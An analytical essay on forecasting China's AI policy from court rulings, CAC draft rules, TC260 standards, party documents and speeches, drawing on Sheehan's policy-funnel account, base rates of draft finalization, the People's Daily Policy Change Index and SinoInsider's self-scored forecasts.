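# Forecasting a state's AI policy from its court rulings, draft standards, local documents and speeches

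## Which documents are read, and how a reading is tested

China-watching means working out what China's leaders plan from the documents they publish, the wording they choose, the officials they appoint and how the state behaves. Outsiders depend on it because the leaders make their main decisions in private. China-watchers now also have a large body of text on artificial intelligence. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index, lists 40 documents from July 2017 to October 2026, including development plans, binding rules for chatbots, drafts open to public comment and diplomatic position papers. Foreign companies, governments and researchers read such texts partly to learn the rules and partly to guess what Beijing will do next.

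A court ruling can quickly be misread. In late April 2026, a court in Hangzhou published its decision against a company that had dismissed a worker after AI took over the job. Hale reported in TechRadar's *China says it is illegal for companies to fire humans* that China had made it illegal to fire workers because AI can replace them. PC Gamer's *No, China hasn't made it illegal to fire humans* corrected the claim, explaining that the court had applied existing labour law to one dismissal and that the dispute was over whether the company had lawful grounds and how much it owed.

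The ruling binds only the two parties, but a weaker version of Hale's reading is still possible, in which the ruling shows where national policy is heading. Whether it can show this depends on who writes which documents in China and on what the reader is trying to forecast.

### Who writes what

The Communist Party's central leadership sets the direction through Central Committee documents, speeches by party leader Xi Jinping, and state media summaries of Politburo study sessions, where the top leaders meet on a single theme. These texts can appear well before the rules. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023) identifies a party outline of December 2020 as the first party document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Less than nine months later, the Cyberspace Administration of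 China (CAC), the regulator that writes most of the country's binding rules on AI services, published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues "opinions", which set policy but are not statutes. Its best-known opinion on AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), or AI Plus, which sets a target for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Ministries then write plans for their own sectors. Four months after AI Plus, eight bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) finalized the text of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

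The National People's Congress (NPC) passes laws, mostly through its Standing Committee, which works from a five-year legislative plan. NPC Observer (2023), a blog that follows the legislature, describes these plans as more than recommendations but less than binding. The party's central leadership has to approve each plan, but the Standing Committee can adjust its agenda from year to year.

Court rulings need more care, because foreign reports often describe any prominent Chinese ruling as a precedent. *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, sorts the cases by weight. Guiding cases carry the most weight. The adjudication committee of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, approves them, and lower courts should refer to them in similar disputes. Reference cases come next, and the SPC's database held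 5,216 of them in December 2025. Typical cases are decided cases that a court edits and publishes as examples. They do not bind other courts, and no authoritative text defines them or ranks one above another. Lawyers still read them because the SPC uses them to signal policy. Its president, Zhang Jun, has argued that a typical case reaches courts and the public faster than a formal interpretation of the law.

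The Hangzhou decision ranks lower. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the city's intermediate court released it in its own set of "typical examples" shortly before the May Day holiday. An intermediate court is two levels below the Supreme People's Court.

TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, writes many of the technical standards on AI. Standards with the prefix GB/T are voluntary in form, while those marked GB are binding. Provinces and cities pass their own regulations, and the central government may later extend a local trial to the whole country.

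The table orders these texts roughly from the strongest legal force to the weakest, and shows how near each stands to the top leaders.

| Document | Issuer | Legal force | Closeness to the top leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone | Close |
| Ministry rule ("measures", "provisions") | Usually the CAC with other ministries | Binds the firms in its scope | Middling |
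| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binds the firms in its scope | Distant |
| Local regulation | Province or city | Binds within the territory | Distant |
| Guiding case | SPC | Lower courts should refer to it | Middling |
| Central Committee document | Party leadership | Directs the party and, through it, the ministries; not a law | Closest |
| State Council opinions | State Council | Set tasks for ministries and local governments; not a statute | Close |
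| Legislative plan | NPC Standing Committee | Guideline | Close |
| Typical case | SPC or a lower court | None beyond the parties | Middling to distant |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary in form | Distant |
| Draft for comment | Any rule-making body | None until final | As for the final text |
| Speech, study-session summary | Xi Jinping, state media | None | Closest |

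The two orderings differ, and much misreading comes from treating them as one. No ministry will contradict a speech by Xi, even though the speech does not bind companies. CAC regulations do bind thousands of companies, but Sheehan found no sign that Xi was involved in the details of any AI rule up to 2023. A manager who wants to know what a chatbot must do next year therefore learns more from a CAC draft than from a speech, however senior the speaker.

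### Four things a reader may try to forecast

Readers often say a document "signals" something without saying what. They may mean that another document will follow, that it will contain certain provisions, that officials will enforce it, or that the leaders want a certain outcome. The case of AI and employment in 2026 illustrates all four.

A forecast that a document will appear is the easiest kind to check, because a document has a title and a date. On 27 January 2026 China's labour ministry announced that official documents on AI's effect on employment were coming, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. On 23 October the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). A forecast in February that a national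 document would come within the year would have been right, and the ministry's announcement alone would have justified it. The Hangzhou ruling came three months after the announcement and added almost no evidence that a document would appear.

A forecast of a policy's contents has to be compared with the policy's text, and the forecast is usually the looser of the two. Before the guidelines came out, Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFLYTEK and a delegate to the NPC, had suggested special unemployment insurance, a grace period of six to twelve months before layoffs, and a system to monitor and warn of job losses. Lü Guoquan of the national trade union federation had cited foreign practices such as a 30% limit on the share of workers in one position who can be replaced, or an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to pay for unemployment benefits. Stephen G. thought that the authorities could take similar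 measures in the near future. The measures in the guidelines, as Xinhua described them, include monitoring and early warning, a mechanism to assess employment risks, and more support for workers who change jobs. They do not include a cap, a tax or a ban on dismissals. Judges could disagree over whether the forecast was half right, because the monitoring system arrived, or wrong, because the costly measures did not.

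An analyst can't check a forecast of enforcement against a single text. Stephen G. notes that employers can get round Chinese labour protections through attrition, short-term contracts and agency staff. Users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu doubted that the rulings would change much, since few workers go through arbitration and an employer who loses may pay little more than it already owed. Published cases are a poor sample, because the bodies that release them choose them for their lesson. Workers could win a run of published cases while thousands of other dismissals go uncontested. The analyst would need figures on dismissals and complaints over several years, and these would come from local governments, which also have to keep business growing.

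Readings of the leaders' ultimate aims are harder still to test, because later events may never show whether they were right. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, an essay on what open sources can reveal about Chinese strategy, gives the example of the party's goal of "world-class" armed forces by mid-century. The phrase could mean modern weapons, the ability to beat the United States in a regional war, or global reach, and the leaders themselves may not have decided which. Official texts are also used to advertise the party's achievements and raise one leader's standing over others, and they go out of date. Nobody reading party documents in 1975 could have predicted the goals of 1985, because Deng Xiaoping's reforms came in between.

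A government's actions can sometimes substitute for the missing evidence. Xi pledged in 2015 that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands, and the pledge was concrete enough that satellite images soon showed China had broken it. There is no such check in sight for AI and jobs. Ruby Scanlon, of the Center for a New American Security, argues that Beijing's worries about employment limit how fast it can push AI into the economy, but AI Plus, with its 90% target, suggests that adopting AI takes priority over protecting jobs. Chinese officials have stated both aims many times, and only a crisis that forced them to choose would show which matters more.

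### Sheehan's account of how AI rules are made

Some of the difficulty would go away if outsiders knew how an idea becomes a rule. In July 2023, Sheehan set out to show how this happens in China. He broke the country's regulations on recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media (2022) and its draft rules on generative AI (2023) into terms and requirements, and began tracing each part back to its source. He did this partly because he hoped to find early signs of new measures in the places where the old ones had started.

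Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a change in the world that starts the process, as ChatGPT did for the generative AI rules. Xi's priorities and party ideology then determine whether the change counts as a problem, and of what kind. Next, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over solutions in what Sheehan calls the world of ideas. Finally, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into a text. The CAC brings an issue to the Central Committee and, if the Committee approves it for regulation, writes a draft, often with help from scholars at think tanks under other ministries. It then recruits those ministries to co-sign the final version. Sheehan writes that ideas "pinball" back and forth between the layers rather than passing through them in strict order.

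The regulation on recommendation algorithms, for example, began in 2017 with the party's anger at ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms decided what users read. While officials and scholars were still debating the response, journalists and academics exposed how delivery platforms' algorithms drove riders to dangerous speeds, and regulators added protections for workers to the final text. A crackdown on large technology firms in 2021 led to limits on price discrimination. Companies can also influence regulation. Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it.

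The account is most useful to a forecaster as a reason to focus less on Xi's speeches and more on the CAC, a few research institutes and the complaints that catch on in the press. It also explains why the contents of a rule can change late. Stephen G. applied it to AI and jobs, and expected journalists to take up the cause of displaced workers while firms stressed productivity.

Sheehan's method has a weakness as a way to predict policy, because he worked backwards from existing rules and so followed only ideas that had led to one. Chinese scholars and journalists raise many problems that never lead to a regulation, and his method cannot show how many. The layers also don't indicate when a regulation will appear. Sheehan did give dates for one forecast, a draft national AI law in late 2023 or 2024, but Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify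 its laws* that the State Council was still working on "comprehensive legislation" in May 2026.

### Testing a reading

A later event can confirm or refute a reading only if the reader made a dated forecast beforehand and stated an outcome that a stranger could check, such as "the CAC will publish final measures on this subject by 31 December". Hale's headline contains neither. A fair test also needs the lead time, which is the gap between the forecast and the event, and the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen regardless of what a particular document contains.

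CAC drafts show why the base rate matters. Sheehan's list and the zh-ai-community index together give both draft and final dates for five of them:

| Rule | Draft | Final | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 126 |
| Synthetic media | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 301 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 93 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 14 March 2025 | 181 |
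| Human-like AI companions and chat services | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 104 |

All five became final within a year, and the median took about four months. Neither list is meant to record drafts that officials quietly dropped, so the true share finalized within a year is probably somewhat lower. Even so, a forecast that a new CAC draft will become final within twelve months is likely to be right and deserves little credit. A correct forecast made before the draft existed, or of which clauses would change, would deserve far more.

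Laws are slower and less certain. NPC Observer calculated that the two previous legislatures reviewed about 75% of the projects in Category I of their five-year plans, the top priorities, and about 25% of those in Category II. These rates are for review, not passage. The 2023 plan has no numbered AI project, but in NPC Observer's translation, an open-ended paragraph at the end of Category I mentions "the healthy development of artificial intelligence." The forecast can depend on how a reader classifies this mention. A reader who treats it as an ordinary Category I project starts with about a 75% chance of review, and one who treats it as an unlisted topic starts much lower.

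Once there is a starting probability, a new document should move it by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the document if the forecast is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the forecast is false. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that Beijing will adopt some new national rule within a year, and then a court publishes a relevant case. If courts publish such a case 60% of the time when a rule is coming and 20% of the time when none is, the ratio is 3. The rule for updating is short:

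new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% probability that a rule is on the way means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If courts would publish the case 60% of the time with a rule on the way and 20% of the time without one, its publication multiplies the odds by 3, to about 1.29, which is a probability of 56% (1.29 divided by 2.29). If courts would publish the case 50% of the time even with no rule on the way, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability rises only to 34%.

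The Hangzhou ruling's likelihood ratio as evidence of a coming national ban looks closer to 1.2 than to 3. The judges applied a test already in the Labour Contract Law, and an arbitration panel in Beijing had reached the same result in a case that the city's labour bureau publicised in December 2025. The judges could easily have ruled the same way if no new policy was being prepared. The court's publication of the case as an example is better evidence, because officials selected it. But Chinese courts publish examples often, and the Supreme People's Court alone issued or helped to issue nearly two dozen groups of typical cases in the last two months of 2025, several of them on labour.

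Several documents should move a forecast more than one does only to the extent that they are independent. *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), a New York Times story republished in Malaysia by The Star, treated three rulings in favour of displaced workers as an early glimpse of Beijing's response. Three independent documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 30% forecast to 92%. If all three rulings came from one publicity campaign, or the later judges simply followed the earlier ones, they are worth little more than one document, and the forecast should rise only to about 56%. Chinese state media and courts repeat approved themes by design, so their documents are rarely independent.

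Analysts compare forecasters over many forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 56% to a rule that then appeared scores 0.19 on that forecast.

The score requires a numerical probability, and China analysts seldom give one. Stephen G. wrote that "more laws and regulations on AI automation can be expected", but gave no probability or deadline. The October guidelines loosely confirm this forecast, but almost any document on the subject, in almost any year, would do the same.

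## Reading the People's Daily: the older record of China-watching

Outsiders have inferred Chinese policy from the party press since the 1950s, long enough to test the method, but few recorded how often they were right. The surviving evidence is mostly remembered successes and misses. Two notable attempts at measurement are a computer index covering almost seventy years of the People's Daily and a firm's scoring of its own forecasts.

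### How the craft worked

In the 1950s and 1960s Western observers had only fragmentary information about China. *Hinter dem Einwegspiegel* ("Behind the One-Way Mirror", 2026), by Messingschlager, a historian in Hamburg, lists their sources: official statements, refugees' accounts, the Hong Kong press, radio broadcasts, photographs and scraps of news from diplomats. The observers called their work Pekingology. Messingschlager's essay for the Lowy Institute describes how they studied official photographs and the seating at major events to see who was rising or falling, and searched the People's Daily, the party's official newspaper, for changes in wording.

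The method depends on the leaders controlling what the newspaper prints. Wu Guoguang edited commentaries there from 1985 to 1989, and *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) summarises his later account of the process. Top officials set the subjects of editorials and revise the drafts, and the party's general secretary has to approve the most important ones. Analysts therefore give an editorial more weight than a signed commentary, and the front page more weight than the inside pages. Editors who ignore the leaders' wishes face punishment. Deng Tuo, the first editor-in-chief after 1949, declined to promote some of Mao's speeches in 1957, and Mao removed him.

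Fixed phrases matter for the same reason. In 2002 the party leader Jiang Zemin announced a "period of strategic opportunity", meaning about twenty years in which a stable world would let China focus on reform at home. Xi repeated the phrase in 2017. The Asan Forum essay recommends watching for any change in that judgement as a sign that Beijing has become more willing to take risks abroad.

The best-known change of wording came after Mao's death. On 7 February 1977 the People's Daily printed a pledge to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed. On 12 May 1978 it carried an article titled "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which implied that Mao's word no longer settled an argument. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms began that December. A careful reader could therefore have learned seven months earlier that Mao's policies were open to revision,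 though not what would replace them. Chan and Zhong link the article to the reforms in hindsight and name nobody who did so at the time.

Messingschlager credits the early Pekingologists with predicting the split between China and the Soviet Union, but names no forecaster and gives no date. In a related field, the political scientist Alexander George reviewed the inferences that American analysts had drawn from Nazi propaganda during the Second World War and found 81% of them correct. Some of those analysts had correctly judged that the German installations Allied aircraft spotted on the French coast in autumn 1943 were real weapon sites, not a hoax. *Predicting Taiwan Strait Crises Using Propaganda* (Hsu and Zhong, 2025) cites the 81% figure in support of its own method. But George was studying a government at war, so his figure is weak evidence of how well the same reading works on a government's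 economic plans.

One of the clearest failures concerns Xi. In January 2013, two months after becoming party leader, he gave a speech to senior officials on upholding socialism. The party journal Qiushi published part of it only in April 2019. Pixy, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics under a pseudonym, argues in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* (2025) that the speech would have shown foreigners at once how different Xi was from earlier leaders. The party's 2013 texts conflicted. In April it ordered officials to fight Western ideas such as constitutional democracy, and in November it announced market reforms, many of which stalled within two years. Analysts who believed the November programme were wrong, and reading the People's Daily more closely would not have given them the January speech.

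### The Policy Change Index

The economists Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong set out to do this kind of reading by computer. They collected 1,910,989 articles that the People's Daily published between May 1946 and March 2019, about 12% of them on the front page. They reasoned that a model that had learned which articles normally reach the front page would start making unusually many or unusually few mistakes when the leaders' priorities changed.

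Chan and Zhong calculate the Policy Change Index for every quarter from 1951 onward. For each quarter, they train a neural network on 60% of the articles from the previous five years and tune it on another 20%. The network receives an article's text and a few facts about it, such as its length and how many articles ran that day, and predicts whether it was on the front page. They test the network first on the remaining 20% and then on articles from the new quarter.

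They can't score the guesses by simple accuracy, because a network that always guessed "not on the front page" would be right about 88% of the time. They use the F1 score instead, which combines precision (the share of predicted front-page articles that really were on the front page) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that the network found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

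index = | F1 on the previous five years − F1 on the new quarter |

If the network scores 0.70 on the five-year sample and 0.55 on the new quarter, the index is 0.15. The formula ignores the sign, so a rise in the score counts as much as a drop of the same size. Chan and Zhong found a drop in early 2004, when the front page began to carry subjects that had previously run inside. They found a jump in early 1993. Reformers and conservatives had been competing for the front page since 1978, which made its content hard to predict, and prediction became easier when the reformers prevailed.

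The index gives only the timing of a change, so the method still relies partly on human judgement, as older China-watching did. To identify the subject of a change, Chan and Zhong drew samples of 75 articles from each category of guess, sorted them into topics by their own judgement, and looked for topics on which the network's error rate had changed.

They compared the index with a list of major events they had compiled from standard histories of the Chinese economy. The table shows the events they discuss, with the lead time measured from the end of the quarter, because a quarter's value can't be calculated earlier.

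| Event | Date | Advance signal in the index | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | May 1958 | Yes | "Months" |
| Cultural Revolution | May 1966 | No | None |
| Economic reform under Deng | December 1978 | Yes | "Months" |
| Tiananmen crackdown and pause in reform | June 1989 | No | None |
| Faster market reform | November 1993 | First quarter of 1993 | 7 months |
| Slower market reform | October 2005 | First quarter of 2004 | 18 months |
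| Four trillion yuan stimulus | November 2008 | No | None |
| Campaign against Western ideas; new market reforms | April and November 2013 | First quarter of 2013 | 3 weeks; 7 months |

The index's misses have plausible explanations. Mao planned the Cultural Revolution in secret, the stimulus was a response to a sudden financial crisis, and the People's Daily ran a single article of little more than a hundred words on the 4 June crackdown. The index can therefore anticipate only policies for which the leaders prepare the public, and a forecaster seldom knows in advance whether a policy will be one of them.

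The hits are weaker than the table suggests. The party had endorsed a "socialist market economy" in October 1992, so by early 1993 anyone who read the news knew that faster reform was coming. Xi's two initiatives of 2013 moved policy in opposite directions, and a spike that fits both would have fitted almost anything. The South China Morning Post, in *Predicting Beijing's thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People's Daily*, noted that the algorithm registered surprise for the three years after Mao died in 1976. A spike in that period may have reflected his death as much as the reforms to come.

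The 2004 signal is the most convincing of the successful predictions, because it came before Hu Jintao, then party leader, first used the slogan "Harmonious Society" that September. How far ahead it came is less certain. *The "Value" of Propaganda* (Chan and Zhong, 2020) puts the lead at five quarters, whereas their earlier paper puts it at seven.

It is unclear how much of this is prediction and how much Chan and Zhong fitted afterwards. In their favour, they trained the network on page numbers alone, not on a list of policy changes, and windows of two and ten years gave results similar to those from the five-year window they chose. But the network represented words with a tool that other researchers had trained on the People's Daily up to 2017, so its representation of a 1958 article reflected later usage, as Chan and Zhong acknowledge.

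A larger problem is that they never define how high a spike must be or how soon an event must follow. They report no major false alarms, but without those definitions it is unclear what would count as one. Their chronology has twelve events after 1951. If an event can follow a spike by as much as seven quarters, as one did after the 2004 spike, then 79 of the 272 quarters between 1951 and 2018 fall close enough before an event to count. A spike on a random date would look like a successful prediction about 29% of the time.

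Forecasts published before the event avoid most of these problems, and the index has produced a few. In trade talks in the spring of 2019, Washington was pressing Beijing to shrink its state sector and drop its industrial policy. Chan and Zhong found that the People's Daily was emphasising both more than before, and wrote in April that Beijing was unlikely to commit credibly to such changes. Zhong later recalled, in the Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (2024), that the talks collapsed two weeks after the signal, when many American experts had expected them to succeed. The success was modest, because a government seldom restructures its economy at a rival's request and the forecast gave no probability or deadline.

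The link between the index and events is looser in Zhong's other example. The index rose in 2020 as the newspaper gave more space to military power, and within months Chinese jets were crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait and Chinese troops were clashing with India's. But Beijing had been putting military pressure on its neighbours for a decade, so a similar incident was likely in any year. Outsiders would also find it hard to reproduce the index, because Chan and Zhong have published their code but cannot release the newspaper's text.

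### Hong Kong, North Korea and Taiwan

During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, Chan and Zhong built a second index to estimate how close Beijing was to a violent crackdown. They trained a model on People's Daily articles about the 1989 protests to guess an article's date from its wording. The newspaper had switched from "demonstrators" to "rioters" in the days before 4 June 1989. They then used the model to find which day of 1989 each article about Hong Kong most resembled. On 5 August 2019, when Chinese police held an anti-riot drill near the border, the coverage matched that of 26 May 1989, nine days before the crackdown. In mid-October, after Beijing and Washington agreed on a first trade deal, the closest match was 8 May.

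No such crackdown followed, and in June 2020 Beijing instead imposed a national security law on the territory. The model could only output a date from 1989, so it could not represent a different outcome. Chan and Zhong (2021) acknowledge in *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* that the method assumes a clear precedent and a government following the same playbook. The model may still have been a fair measure of how hostile the coverage was.

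*Predicting North Korea's Policy Changes Through Propaganda* (Ji and Zhong, 2024) applied the original method to Rodong Sinmun, the ruling party's newspaper, using four years of articles to judge the next three months. On 1 April 2023 the index stood at 0.10, mainly because ten articles on defence had reached the front page when the model predicted they would not. Twelve days later North Korea launched the Hwasong-18, its first solid-fuel long-range missile. But the index had peaked at 0.14 on 1 March, when the unexpected articles concerned social policy and ideology, and Ji and Zhong found no major event to match. Their list has twelve major events in two years, so one was likely to occur soon after any spike. They describe the approach as at best "only as predictive as the government is predictable".

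Hsu and Zhong designed their Taiwan index more carefully in one respect, tuning it on one period and testing it on another. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate People's Daily articles for hostility to Taiwan and the United States, the prospect of military activity and talk of unification. They adjusted the questions until the ratings tracked the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, then ran them on 2022–24. The ratings moved most just before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. They hardly moved in April 2023, although China responded to a meeting between Taiwan's president and Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, with military exercises that lasted until 10 April. GPT-4o mini had probably read accounts of both the 1995 crisis and the Pelosi visit during training, which would weaken the separation between the two periods.

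Researchers have since tried comparing government directives with each other, which avoids relying on the newspaper. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) uses a classifier to sort pairs of Chinese directives by whether the later one widens, narrows or reverses the earlier one. Among AI directives issued under Xi up to 2024, it counted 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. Most pairs showed no change of direction, especially in the provinces. The classifier describes past changes, but its counts give forecasters a useful base rate. Excluding reversals, about 93% of the changes widened the earlier policy.

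### SinoInsider marks its own forecasts

SinoInsider, a firm that sells analysis of Chinese politics, publishes a list of forecasts each December and later reports how many came true. Its *China 2022 Outlook Review* (2023) counts 38 of 41 forecasts as correct, or 92.7%. The firm counted 24 of 27 for 2024 and, in its *China 2025 Outlook Review*, 27 of 32 for 2025. Few China analysts publish any score, so the practice deserves some credit. But SinoInsider wrote the questions, chose the evidence and decided the results, and it advertises the totals to prospective subscribers.

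Many of SinoInsider's forecasts for 2022 were close to certain, such as that layoffs at large companies would continue, that more large firms would default, and that Beijing would go on using coast guard and militia vessels in disputed waters. Others were worded in ways that are hard to contradict, such as that Xi "could break political norms" in appointing allies and that Beijing "could vigorously promote" its digital currency. If each of the 41 statements had a 90% chance of being right whoever made it, about 37 would have come true, one fewer than the firm's score.

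The three misses include some of the most precise statements on the list. SinoInsider expected consumer inflation to rise and stay high, producer prices to fall but remain somewhat high, and Hong Kong's legislature to pass a national security bill under Article 23 of the territory's constitution. The Hong Kong government withdrew the bill in October 2022. SinoInsider counted the withdrawal as a miss, then used it as evidence for another forecast, that Xi "may make surprising moves" to win a third term.

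Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends heavily on who judges it. The firm had forecast that Beijing would be careful in military incidents around Taiwan. It counted August 2022 as confirmation because the army waited for Pelosi to leave before starting its exercises, but Hsu and Zhong treat the same events as a spiral of escalation that some observers rank as a new Taiwan Strait crisis.

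SinoInsider's forecasts about people are better, because anyone can check a name. It claims to have correctly forecast five of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, 16 of the 24 Politburo members and 160 of the 205 Central Committee members chosen at the October 2022 party congress. One of the seven was Xi, whom almost everyone expected to stay. SinoInsider's *2022 track record* also lists a report from a month before the congress that offered five scenarios for the top bodies, so a reader would need to know which one the firm scored. In early October it also suggested that Xi could relax the zero-Covid policy, which happened two months later. This may be its best forecast, although it described the change only as a possibility.

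### The rumours of 2025

In the summer of 2025 several newspapers reported that Xi might be losing power. According to the China Heritage account, the Daily Telegraph reported signs of trouble, the New York Post claimed that Xi was "conspicuously missing" from the People's Daily, and one influencer claimed that Hu Jintao was secretly running the country. On 30 June the Politburo discussed new regulations for the party's central coordinating bodies, which some took as a limit on Xi. He was still in charge at the end of the year.

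These claims were riskier than most of SinoInsider's, since a leader's fall is rare and hard to miss. Pixy rejected the reading of the June meeting at the time, arguing that a Leninist party uses rules as tools for its leader, that Xi had already bent the party's retirement norm for allies while holding others to it, and that the regulations covered the central bodies Xi had used to gather power. Pixy also recommends a question from Martin Petersen, a former CIA official who drew lessons from the agency's analysis of the 1989 crackdown: if the analysis is right, what should an analyst be seeing that isn't there? If Xi had been losing control, appointments and purges should have begun to go against his wishes, and new regulations were weak evidence of that.

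Messingschlager recalls that false reports of a military coup spread in much the same way in 2022, from exile groups to the sensationalist press. Dismissing rumours can also be a mistake. When the foreign minister, Qin Gang, disappeared from view in 2023, the rumours of trouble were correct, though even well-informed analysts could not say why he had disappeared.

### Fewer sources, and what careful readers can still do

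From the 1980s, researchers could check what the party published by interviewing officials, working in some archives and comparing central orders with local practice. Messingschlager argues that they now have fewer independent sources to compare, though China has not become a black box again, since the state publishes more than ever. Archives may be legally open but hard to use. The 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law made officials and academics warier of talking to foreigners, and data laws have made some information unavailable.

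Two of Messingschlager's examples matter for forecasting policy on AI and jobs. In the summer of 2023 the statistics bureau stopped publishing unemployment rates by age group, just as youth unemployment had become a sensitive subject. It resumed in early 2024 but excluded students from the figures for people aged 16 to 24, so the old and new series can't be compared directly. Chinese courts once put vast numbers of judgments online, but they have removed some, and studies find that sensitive cases are under-represented. The Supreme People's Court now promotes its database of reference cases, which it selects itself.

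Beijing also works against outside readers. According to Pixy, it withholds documents or releases only parts of them, passes on instructions by word of mouth, cancels press conferences, and gives foreigners approved interpretations and translations. It also delays publication. In January 2025 Qiushi printed the main part of a speech that Xi had given in February 2023. Pixy thinks the timing of such releases is informative. That may be true, but it is easy to find a reason for any date afterward.

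Several scholars reply that the older methods were built for these conditions. Erickson, in *Studying a Closing China*, recommends two 2024 publications: Jonah Victor's article on Beijing's tighter control of information, published in the CIA's journal, and a collection by four veteran analysts, Joseph Fewsmith, Thomas Fingar, Alice Miller and Frederick Teiwes. According to the collection's introduction, scholars of the 1960s and 1970s got "so many things about China right" without access. *Beijingology 2.0* (2022) proposes combining the older methods with computer analysis of texts and research on political elites. Neither claim comes with a count of hits and misses like George's.

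Messingschlager replies more cautiously that analysts should ask who produced a source, for whom, and what has since been deleted, and should claim no more certainty than the evidence supports. With fewer sources to compare, analysts can be tempted to read too much into those that remain, as Pekingologists sometimes did.

The closing of sources does the most damage to forecasts of how AI rules are enforced, because these depend on the court judgments, interviews and local statistics that are now disappearing. Forecasts of new rules are less affected. The CAC has to publish its rules for companies to follow them, so a forecaster can still check whether a rule appeared and what it requires.

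## Draft standards and draft rules on generative AI

Draft rules are convenient for a forecaster because they have a date and a full text that anyone can later compare with the final version. CAC drafts have become final so reliably that predicting a draft will be finalized shows little skill. The open questions are which clauses will survive and how regulators will judge compliance. TC260's standards often describe how compliance will be judged.

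### How a TC260 text becomes binding

TC260's least formal documents are its practice guides, which are not binding. In the foreword to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) ("Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards"), a draft on the safe use of AI applications, the committee's secretariat defines these guides as technical documents that publicise standards and give practical advice. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, Ant Group, two large state banks and a technical centre under the CAC helped draft this one, so the main companies and their regulator have discussed its contents well before any rule exists.

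TC260 can develop a guide into a draft standard, open it to comment and then publish a final version. A final GB standard binds companies directly, but a GB/T standard gains force only if regulators use it. For example, regulators can write a broad duty into a CAC rule, such as assessing a service's safety, and then judge each company's assessment against the standard.

Filing procedures give regulators a chance to do this. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes one in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A company must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launching an AI companion, and app stores must check the assessment before listing the app. A company that ignored a voluntary standard would break no law, but it might struggle to get its app into the stores.

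Rules often come before standards, which makes it harder to predict rules from standards. The CAC's final generative AI measures, issued in July 2023, foreshadowed the detailed security requirements for generative AI services, which followed on 29 February 2024.

The rules on AI companions seem to be following the same order. After the CAC published its draft in December 2025, SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, predicted that national standards would follow, because a high-level rule could not set the numerical thresholds that companies would need. Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* ("New rules on human-like AI services take effect"), reported that Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, named supporting standards among the next steps on 15 July 2026, the day the final rules took effect. His institute is listed first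 among the drafters of TC260's January guide, so his remark is better evidence than an outside expert's prediction. It is still a statement of intent, and SESEC gave no deadline or probability.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The duty to label AI-generated content dates from the synthetic media rules of November 2022. They required a "conspicuous label in a reasonable position" on content that might confuse or mislead the public, as Sheehan noted, and left companies to work out what that meant. On 14 September 2024 the CAC published draft measures on labels and a draft technical standard. It issued the final measures on 14 March 2025, effective 1 September 2025.

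A company that began when the drafts came out had 352 days to prepare, compared with 171 for one that waited for the final text. A forecaster who read the 2022 rules and expected more detailed ones had to wait 28 months for them. The two drafts of September 2024 should count as one piece of evidence because the authorities prepared them as a package.

The later rules are much more specific. Barbara Li, a lawyer at Reed Smith, wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that they require visible labels on chatbots, AI writing tools, synthetic voices, face swaps and immersive scenes. Hidden marks, such as watermarks, are enough for other content. Platforms have to alert users when they detect or suspect AI-generated material. The 2022 rules pointed to labelling in general, but a reader could not have predicted from the phrase "reasonable position" that platforms would have to look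 for unlabelled content.

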